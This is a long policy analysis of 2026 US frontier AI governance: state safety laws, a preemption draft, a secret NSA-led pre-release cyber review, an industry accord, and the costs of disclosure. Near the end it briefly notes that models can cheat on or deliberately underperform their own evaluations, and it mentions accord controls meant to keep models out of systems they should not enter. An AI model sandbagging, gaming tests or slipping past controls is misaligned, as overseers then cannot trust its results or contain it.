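Governors answer the complaint about fifty state rulebooks by blaming Congress for not acting. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that neither Congress nor the president had been willing to enact a law like it, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Hochul made the same point about New York's law, and Newsom had anticipated it in his veto message. This explanation of why states acted is hard to fault, because more than two years after Newsom's message there was still no national standard for a state law to obstruct.

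The case for leaving the subject to the states permanently is weaker. An engineered pandemic or a runaway cyberattack would cross state lines, and the federal government has the classified knowledge and the testers. State legislators seem to accept this, since all three laws let a company meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois also requires that standard to include independent audits. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether Washington would replace the state duties with comparable ones or just remove them.

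A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026 would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the state laws. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a company that broke the federal rules for 30 days could owe $30 million. California caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million.

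According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The bill itself did not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it. Other laws would not apply during the three years, including a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data.

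Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the existing floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. If New York learned from an incident in 2027 that 72 hours was too long, or that its definition of an incident was too narrow, the draft might force it to wait until the preemption expired or Congress amended the law. California enacted SB 53 only a year after vetoing SB 1047, and passed SB 813 less than a year later, so three years is a long time to stop states from experimenting. Supporters could reply that the expiry date would force Congress to revisit the subject, and that a federal duty would reach developers in states that will never pass their own laws.

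With a federal minimum, Congress would not have to choose between these positions. The minimum would apply to companies in every state and leave stricter state laws in force, though companies would get less of the uniformity they want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2026, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan was reworking a later bill with Obernolte so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

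## Why did Washington return to testing before release in 2026?

While Congress argued about overriding state laws, the White House set up a federal review of new models without asking for legislation. The administration's main concern was hacking. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. A model that can do this can also help a network's owners find and repair weaknesses, so officials with networks to protect had a reason to want such models before criminals or foreign governments had anything similar.

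The plan was awkward for an administration that had cancelled mandatory reporting on its first day. The comparison with drug approval was bound to alarm officials who had spent a year cutting rules.

Both camps could claim to be following existing policy. Lutnick had told CAISI to study "demonstrable risks," and Mythos Preview's results were about as clear an example as could be found before anyone was harmed. But he had also promised not to limit innovators, and a wait before release would limit them. Judging by the drafts of the executive order that followed, the two sides disagreed more about how long the government could have exclusive access to a model than about whether it should have access at all.

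### From 90 days to 30

A draft order in May would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The White House withdrew the draft on 21 May, reportedly after lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI.

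Work on the order continued. The government has since acknowledged a draft dated 24 May, and on 29 May *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, listed the order as reportedly under renegotiation. Trump signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, with a limit of 30 days. The only other notable change BGR found was the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted.

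If lobbying explains the change, it shortened the companies' wait but left the plan in place. Musk probably did not simply reject government testing, since his company xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI two weeks before the withdrawal.

Thirty days is long enough to test whether a model can hack. Even on UK AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took less than two days. Repairs take longer, because somebody has to write a patch for each flaw the model finds, check that the patch breaks nothing, and install it on machines that a hospital may be using. Defenders could fix more flaws in 90 days, though each extra week costs the developer money.

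### What does section 3 offer a developer?

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The test measures "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Under the Federal Register text, officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see its own score.

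The framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The partners are there to strengthen the defence of critical infrastructure, so they might include a bank or an electricity company. If the fictional Californian company gives the government its new model on 1 March, its partners could have the model by 31 March. The order sets no date for the public release, which could come a week or several months later, so describing the scheme as a 30-day wait before release is a simplification.

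The order is also narrow because its classified test covers only hacking. A model could give dangerous help to someone making a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. The federal government still tests for that kind of danger mainly through CAISI's separate agreements with the companies.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, takes part only because the three departments must consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" NIST's director. The agency with the most experience testing American models under agreement thus became one of several advisers, while the security agencies took charge. The best argument for the change is that the security agencies know more about real attacks. But CAISI tests for more kinds of risk and, until recently, had published some of its results.

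Section 3 ends with a clause that bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause gives companies limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under that section and leaves all other federal powers unchanged. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that believed officials were running a disguised licensing scheme could not sue on the clause alone.

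### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. More than a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not released it.

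Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Officials first released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer had joined the discussions.

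The main refusal came on 30 October, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over the key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, citing grounds that included national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of advice to the president. Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI disputes, had found no court ruling on those grounds by early November (*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The framework is not known to have been published since.

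The letter came with an index of the withheld records, which is the best public evidence of how the scheme works. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the index lists:

- a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- the seven-page draft order of 24 May, which the government identified as the record on the scheme's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

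The names came from confidential customer lists that the companies had given the National Cyber Director's office. The messages averaged more than two a week, and the earliest was sent five weeks before the framework, so the White House was clearing individual customers before it had finished the rules for doing so. The index doesn't show whether officials ever rejected a name. If they approved every one, the clearance was close to a formality, but if they often refused, they were deciding which businesses could defend themselves with the newest models.

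### Has voluntary review become approval?

Doubts about whether the framework would be voluntary began before it was final. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether companies could really refuse as an open question.

The clearest case of the government stopping a release happened outside the framework. In June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market. The reason on record is a vulnerability that Amazon reported. Officials' distrust of Anthropic after the dispute over early access to Mythos may explain why they chose such a drastic remedy instead of requesting a repair. The controls stayed in force until four weeks after Trump signed an order disclaiming licensing.

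The suspension didn't contradict the order, because export controls rest on separate law. But after June, every developer knew that the government was able and willing to take a model off the market. A company deciding whether to take part in a voluntary review would have to consider that.

In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's reporting, quotes the company's announcement that it was coordinating with the government to widen access, at home and abroad, as soon as possible. This is good evidence that the government had a say in who got the model, but it doesn't show that the government imposed the original limit, because Anthropic might have chosen a narrow release for such a model anyway.

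The National Cyber Director's office asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from UK AISI. The request concerned testing by an ally and had no direct effect on sales. But refusing would have risked displeasing the White House, and Anthropic appears to have complied, which shows how much officials can get from a company by asking.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, describing a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime under which a developer would need approval to release an advanced model. It adds in brackets that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It gives no evidence for that comparison there, so the only support for it is the known cases.

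| | Licensing, as in the MONITOR Act | The federal approach in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without approval | Illegal | Legal, as far as the June order is concerned |
| Early users of a covered model | Depends on the terms of approval | Company and government choose them, and the White House clears names |
| Way to stop a release | Withhold approval | Ask the company, or use another power such as export controls |
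| Rules on what qualifies | In the law and regulations made under it | In a classified test and an unpublished framework |
| If the company disagrees | It can challenge a formal decision | The order gives it no right to enforce |

The comparison is fair for early access. When a White House office reviews a company's customer list and sends back the names it has cleared, it is approving customers, regardless of the term used in the framework.

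The claim is too strong when applied to public release. None of the cases shows a company being told not to release a model it had submitted under the framework. The one forced withdrawal came after the model's release, whereas a licensing agency would have had to approve the model first. The best test would be a company releasing a covered model without waiting, but there is no known case of that. From outside, companies' behaviour would look the same whether they wait because they have to or because early government testing suits them and 30 days is tolerable.

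The informal approach could be harsher than licensing in one respect. A licensing agency normally has to give reasons for its decision, which a company can challenge in court. A company that holds back a model after a call from the White House has no decision to appeal. But officials with only requests and a few blunt legal tools can't routinely delay a determined company, as a licensing agency could.

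Even campaigners for stronger rules think the government already has some power to block models. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objected in October that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was, which suggests that the present system is not purely advisory.

### An accord on one page

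The June order addressed hacking and covered the weeks just before a model's release. The summer's incidents happened during testing, so a review that starts when a model is nearly ready to sell would not have prevented them.

On 29 September, Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made safety promises at the White House in 2023, so fewer large developers signed the accord than made those promises.

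The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeping models from getting into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

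Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the White House "apparently went in the other direction" from the June order, towards what Trump called self-policing. The summary is right about who does the checking, since the accord leaves it to the companies and people they hire. But the accord didn't replace the June framework, so a company that signed the accord could still have to wait for the NSA. The accord also covers dangers and stages of development that the framework misses.

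Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. The accord's greatest practical value may be that it publicly lists what each company intends to do. If a signatory has no outside auditor next year, journalists and members of Congress will know to ask about it.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force?

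On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work.

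The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its formal purpose is to keep America in the lead, and Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, so the report could easily favour opportunities. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the Force's early work included considering how to hold AI companies to account under existing liability laws.

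It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Susie Wiles was chief of staff when Trump set it up, but he replaced her with Stephen Miller on 6 November, three days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, as Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?* recounts. Section 3 of the June order also gives the chief of staff a role in designing the classified test. Miller may share Wiles's views on reviewing models, but the review has hardly any published rules, so if he doesn't, he could change how it works in practice without amending any of them.

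### What must happen by the end of January?

The Force met the six companies on 3 December and announced the first dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's wording.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
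| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement on the accord, which had none, but they leave a company only four weeks, over Christmas, to find one of the few qualified auditors. A company in a hurry will tend to hire whoever is available and already knows its systems, and that person may well have worked for it before. The published terms don't set out who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings.

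The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards and will at first have little to audit against. This could be useful if they help to write demanding standards, but they would then be less independent when judging whether those standards were good. Because the standards are internal, two companies could both comply while doing quite different things.

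The wording for the board committee is the weakest of the four because the company promises only to aim to hold a meeting by 31 January, so it can miss that date without breaking its promise.

The security problem that prompted the return to testing has meanwhile grown. Hashim and colleagues report that, in the same week, the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because replacing the encryption in thousands of systems takes years and has to start early. They also help explain why the security agencies want to see what a model can do before its release.

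### Objections to the federal approach

The most common complaint about the review is its secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines or secret safety tests for cars. The columnist still partly defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and that the review is really meant to give the government a head start on new means of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

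That defence works for the customer lists and for the test itself, since publishing the tasks would let developers train on them and could tell foreign governments which attacks the NSA worries about. It is much less convincing for the procedure. The government could tell companies and the public when a developer should approach it, how long each stage lasts and who makes the decision, without revealing any test questions. The government says none of the 60 pages contains anything it could separate out and release, which is hard to believe for a seven-page framework offered to private companies. If the columnist is right about the purpose, officials should also avoid presenting the review as a check that models are safe.

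Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy also favors big companies, because they are the ones that have read the rules, and reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's account of its lawsuit, the framework applies only to certain models whose code the developers keep private. Officials might therefore say that open developers didn't need a preview, but this limit creates a worse problem, because it leaves open-weight models unreviewed. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about four months behind in hacking, so reviewing closed American models gives defenders little time.

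Others object that one agency has too much control over the standard. The NSA helps design the test, and its director decides which models the standard covers. The agency also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking and might prefer to keep such a model from others for a while. The order provides some protection, since three departments share the design and the director must consult several other officials, though most of those officials serve in the security agencies or the White House. Many regulators also write a standard and then apply it, but they usually do so in public, and a court can review the result. An easy additional safeguard would be for CAISI to give a second opinion based on its own tests.

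Protect Democracy's most serious worry is favouritism. Allen writes that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can have them, and that this administration has a record of playing companies off against each other. Anthropic's treatment gives the worry some support, because the Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute and the White House forced out a CAISI director who had worked at Anthropic. But the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 within weeks, kept working with Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 and invited its chief executive to sign the accord. There is no public case of similar models from a friendly and an unfriendly company being treated differently under the framework.

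Outsiders couldn't find such a case if it existed, because they don't know which models went through the review or how they scored. For the same reason, an honest official couldn't prove that the process is fair. Favouritism among customers would be even harder to spot. If the White House cleared one bank for early access but not its rival, the rival would have weaker defences for a month or more and might never learn why.

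The same group argues that the scheme has no legal authority of any kind. This objection is weaker if the scheme is voluntary, because the president doesn't need a statute to have officials examine a model that a company freely offers them. But if companies cannot refuse, the scheme would need a law behind it, as would any ban on releasing software without permission. The objection therefore depends on the evidence that companies cannot refuse, which is currently suggestive but not conclusive.

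Finally, critics point out that neither the June order nor the accord penalizes a company that breaks its promises. The administration answers that existing law already provides penalties. The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Under the same law, a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor could face a case for deceiving the public.

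This sanction is real but slow, and it applies more readily to false statements than to careless testing. A company that openly announced it had dropped its auditor would probably avoid it. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors. He helps lead the Force, which works with the companies on their commitments, and chairs the commission investigating them. The promises carry more weight while he holds both jobs, but a company's standing with the Force and its legal troubles also partly depend on the same person.

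## What does disclosure cost, and does it slow innovation?

Disclosure can cost a company money in four ways, which opponents of disclosure rules often treat as a single burden. The company pays staff to write and check reports. It may lose sales while it waits for outsiders to finish a test. It takes on legal risk, because a regulator or a plaintiff can use its statements against it. And whatever it tells outsiders could leak to a rival or help a thief. Published estimates mostly cover staff and paperwork, probably the smallest of the four costs.

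### Staff and paperwork

In a 2024 Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its proposed reporting rule would take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. It did not break the hours down by task. If the rule had covered 15 companies, the most BIS expected, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one person's time every quarter. Even at $400 an hour, the whole industry would have paid $2 million a year.

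The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told BIS that this estimate was much too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*. They had an interest in a higher number, but two weeks looks short for describing every large training run, its security and its test results, and then answering follow-up questions within seven days. The head of a payments company guessed that the cost would be $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Official paperwork estimates can be wrong in either direction. The same article cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 such estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

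The article's own method is no better. Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours, and admits that all the estimates are "heroic". *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the same approach. The chatbots estimated that complying with an earlier text of the RAISE Act would take a developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Chatbots have no records of what compliance costs. Still, at $400 an hour, the highest of these estimates comes to only $1.1 million.

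Two legislative analyses of California's SB 53 estimate its cost to the state but not to companies. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. This estimate was for the July 2025 text, which sent incident reports to the attorney general and required annual audits from 2030. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeats the figures for the final bill, although legislators had by then moved the reports to another office and dropped the audits. The bill's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which is plausible for a company that already publishes its framework and test results.

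*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European Commission expected its proposed simplification of the AI Act to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would come from ending companies' duty to teach their staff about AI, and most of the rest from postponing the high-risk rules. None of the savings listed comes from frontier developers' duties to test models and report to the AI Office, so the total doesn't show how much those duties cost. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, and it conceded that some costs could be higher than in its original assessment of the AI Act, which had put the maximum for a company at €10,000.

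The most detailed cost estimate for frontier developers is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the policy non-profit The Future Society. It priced the strictest draft of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, a second outside evaluation after failing the first, and a system for documentation and quality control. It also assumed that internal tests would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training computing power.

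| Extra cost per model | Trained with 10²⁴ operations | Trained with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | About €824,000 | About €1.4 million |
| Investment needed to build the model | €61 million | €2.0 billion |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

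The Future Society used these results to recommend stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer low numbers. Its figure for outside evaluation now looks too low. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access alone, which is most of what The Future Society allowed for all of an outside evaluator's work. But even if outside evaluation cost ten times The Future Society's figure, compliance for the larger model would cost only about a quarter of one per cent of the investment.

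Taxpayers paid for the BIS, Californian and European figures. BIS wanted its rule to look cheap, while the Commission wanted its cuts to look valuable. Of the two private organisations, one tends to favour regulation and the other tends to oppose it. None of these estimates is based on the accounts of a frontier developer that has complied with a disclosure law. Large developers have been subject to SB 53 since January 2026, so if the burden is heavy, they could now publish better figures to show it.

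The estimates also cover only rules that mostly require reports. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, distinguish administrative costs from the substantive costs of changing a product to meet a standard. Substantive costs can be much larger. They cite an estimate that quality requirements in nuclear power add 23% to the cost of a plant's concrete and 41% to the cost of its steel. A law that required a particular level of safety before release could impose substantive costs, which the hours above would not help predict.

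### The same team at two companies

Suppose compliance takes a team costing $4 million a year, a hypothetical figure well above the estimates so far. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and about 0.006% for one with $65 billion, so the smaller company spends 130 times as large a share. For a company with $20 million in revenue, the share would be 20%.

This is why California, New York and Illinois apply most of their duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. One drawback is that a developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on nearly all the duties at once. Another is that a fast-growing AI company with $500 million in revenue may be losing money, in which case its investors pay for the team.

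### What does a month's delay cost?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a model held the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. If a company had just built the best model and expected to lead for that long, a 30-day hold on its release would use up about three-fifths of the lead. A 90-day hold, the maximum in the draft order of May 2026, would last nearly twice as long as the lead, so a rival might overtake the model before anyone could buy it.

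A month's delay could cost far more than a compliance team. If the new model would have raised a company's $65 billion annual revenue by 5%, a month without it would cost about $270 million, nearly 70 times the team's annual cost of $4 million. The 5% is invented, but delay would still cost more than the team if the effect were much smaller.

The real loss is probably smaller. The June order allows at most 30 days, and officials may finish sooner. The window can also overlap with tests the company would do anyway, since the safety policies that METR compared already call for evaluations before deployment. A company that had planned three weeks of its own testing would lose nine days to a full 30-day window.

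A hold on releasing new models does little to harm a company's position against its rivals if they observe it too. Suppose one company finishes its model on 1 March and a rival finishes a better one on 19 April. If both wait 30 days, they release on 31 March and 19 May, and the first company still leads for 49 days. If only the first company waits, it leads for 19 days. Under a shared hold, customers still wait an extra month for better models.

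The delays need not accumulate, either. The company can use the finished model internally and train the next one while it waits, so its tenth model would be one month late rather than ten. This argument is weaker for a company that needs revenue from one model to pay for the next.

All of this applies only to a hold before release. State disclosure laws don't require one, and a company can write its launch-day report while the tests are running.

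### Lawsuits and leaks

Legal risk is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on how the law defines a violation. The July 2025 text of SB 53 had penalties of up to $10 million, ten times the cap in the final law. For the company with $65 billion in revenue, the European Union's maximum fine would be almost $2 billion. An ordinary lawsuit that quotes a company's own incident report could also be expensive. The estimates above don't include these risks.

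Vague duties worry developers most. AI Alliance's *RAISE Act campaign*, which advocates for open-source developers, objected to an "unreasonable risk" standard in an earlier version of New York's act. It argued that developers who let anyone download a model cannot foresee every way people might misuse it, and that laboratories might move research out of the state to avoid liability. Both arguments had some merit against a duty to judge whether a model is too risky to release, but they are much weaker against the reporting duties in the rewritten act.

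Leaks of the disclosed information could be more serious than fines. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The reports would have covered how each developer protected its model's weights, so the collected reports would have been an obvious target for foreign spies.

By The Future Society's figures, if a model cost €2 billion to build and disclosure raised the chance of losing all of its value to theft by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be €2 million, more than the €1.4 million estimated for all the compliance work on the model. This calculation overstates the danger, because a developer keeps its own copy of a stolen model and the American disclosure laws do not require developers to hand over the weights. But it suggests that lawmakers who want to reduce the burden of disclosure should worry at least as much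 about how securely officials store reports as about how long the reports are.

Lawmakers have let companies protect sensitive information by redacting what they publish. The version of New York's act that passed in 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" to protect trade secrets and public safety, according to the National Law Review. But redaction doesn't protect what a company sends to the government in full. Illinois's rule that lets developers keep audit documents on their own premises is a better model for the most sensitive material.

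### How much of the lead over China could a delay use up?

AI companies argued against mandatory testing in May 2026 partly because Chinese firms faced no equivalent requirement, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. President Trump called off that month's planned signing of an AI executive order over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

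CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 put the American lead at about six months overall and four months in cyber skills. The table shows how much of each lead a hold would use up if American companies waited the full time and Chinese companies did not wait.

| Length of hold | Share of the four-month lead in cyber skills | Share of the six-month lead overall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 16% |
| 90 days | 74% | 49% |

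On these numbers, the industry had a good argument against a 90-day hold and a much weaker one against a 30-day hold. But the lead in cyber skills has been shrinking, and if it fell to two months, a 30-day hold would use up half of it.

The percentages also equate a later release with a loss of ability. During a hold, the American company still has its model, and the US government is examining it. The hold shrinks the company's lead in released models, which matters for sales but less for national defence. If Chinese firms do train their models on the output of American ones, a later American release would delay the Chinese models as well.

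The risk of theft is a better argument for asking companies about their security than for delaying a release. A country that stole the best American model would erase the six-month lead at once, while a 30-day hold would shorten it by at most one month. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the hold would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by about 17 percentage points, because a one-in-six chance of losing six months is as bad as the certain loss of one. No review is likely to cut the risk that much, and the review in the June order tests how well a model can hack, not how well its developer guards it. Officials can ask companies about their security, as BIS wanted to do, without delaying a release.

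Undisclosed flaws are a better reason to test before release, because a developer can lose more selling time by missing a flaw than by waiting for a test. Had testers found the vulnerability in Claude Fable 5 during a hold, Anthropic might have repaired it before launch instead of losing weeks of sales. OpenAI needed only one business day to fix the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Two cases are too few to establish an average, and another company might have faced a milder remedy than Anthropic did.

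### Do disclosure rules entrench large firms?

O'Keefe and Frazier describe the worry that regulation favours large firms because they can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups. The example of the two companies supports this worry, since the same team costs the smaller company a far bigger share of its revenue.

Lawmakers tried to spare small firms the cost of disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that neither California's law nor New York's is aimed at small developers. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under New York's act, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The Future Society estimates that a company needs about €2 billion of investment to build a model at the laws' computing threshold. Compared with that investment, a compliance team is a minor obstacle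 to a new competitor.

Relief from paperwork may not do much for smaller firms. The European Commission proposed extending the AI Act's lighter rules for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. It expected the change to help another 8,250 companies (*Digital Package*) and to save them a total of €2.5 million a year (Niestadt), or about €300 each.

Rules could more plausibly favour large firms by causing delay. While a release is on hold, an established company can keep selling its older models, but a start-up with a single product has nothing to sell and still has to pay its staff. If the start-up is raising money, investors may also place less value on a model that nobody outside the company can try. Requiring outside audits could have a similar effect while auditors are scarce, because the largest companies can book them first and pay them more.

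Omaar separately warned that the thresholds in the BIS rule could burden open-source projects. The warning was reasonable, since the rule had no revenue threshold and would have covered universities too. It applies less to the state laws, because an open-source developer with over $500 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold is a large company.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the regulation debate, suggest a way to reduce both the compliance burden and the advantage it gives large firms. AI systems should increasingly be able to run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. A law could therefore include an "automatability trigger" that delays its requirements until AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Small companies would benefit most because they have the fewest staff to spare.

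Automating compliance suits routine reports better than safety tests. Models can cheat on evaluations or deliberately do badly on them, so a regulator would want strong evidence before accepting the results of a model's tests of itself. Waiting for compliance to become cheap could also leave the public without reports during the years when models are first becoming dangerous. Automation would do little about legal risk or leaks, which could cost more than the staff time that automation saves.

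### Does trusted testing speed adoption?

Testing might speed adoption, as British ministers argue. A hospital or a bank cannot easily judge how a frontier model will respond to an attack, and a hundred banks would waste money by each running the same tests. One good independent result could replace much of that work.

The research Niestadt cites is divided. Väyrynen and colleagues argue that the AI Act "sets guardrails, not barriers" and could increase public trust and legal clarity, so that companies innovate with more confidence. Holst and colleagues find that some of the Act's transparency requirements may affect innovation, and want legislators to define "transparency". As Niestadt summarises their work, both groups discuss what the Act could do without measuring how quickly firms bought AI before and after somebody tested it.

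Testing can help a buyer only if the buyer can read the results, and much of the American government's testing is secret. A hospital learns almost nothing from knowing that a model was reviewed confidentially against unknown standards. The promise of faster adoption is therefore a much stronger argument for published evaluations than for secret ones.

Published results will also slow some sales. A software company that reads about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks may keep the model away from its code until it has better monitoring. The model's developer loses revenue in the meantime, but the customer may avoid a much larger loss. Researchers could test whether published independent evaluations speed adoption overall by comparing how quickly banks and hospitals start using similar models with and without them.

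## Should testing and disclosure be voluntary or compulsory?

If customers prefer safer models, a company with good test results has a reason to publish them even if no law requires it. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under favourable conditions nearly every seller will disclose.

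Suppose the safety of AI companies' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company can prove its score for free but cannot fake it. Buyers pay more for models they expect to be safer, and they assume that a silent company is as safe as the average silent company. If all the companies stay silent, buyers expect 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The rest average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average keeps falling until every company above 0 has published, and the company at 0 has nothing to gain by doing so.

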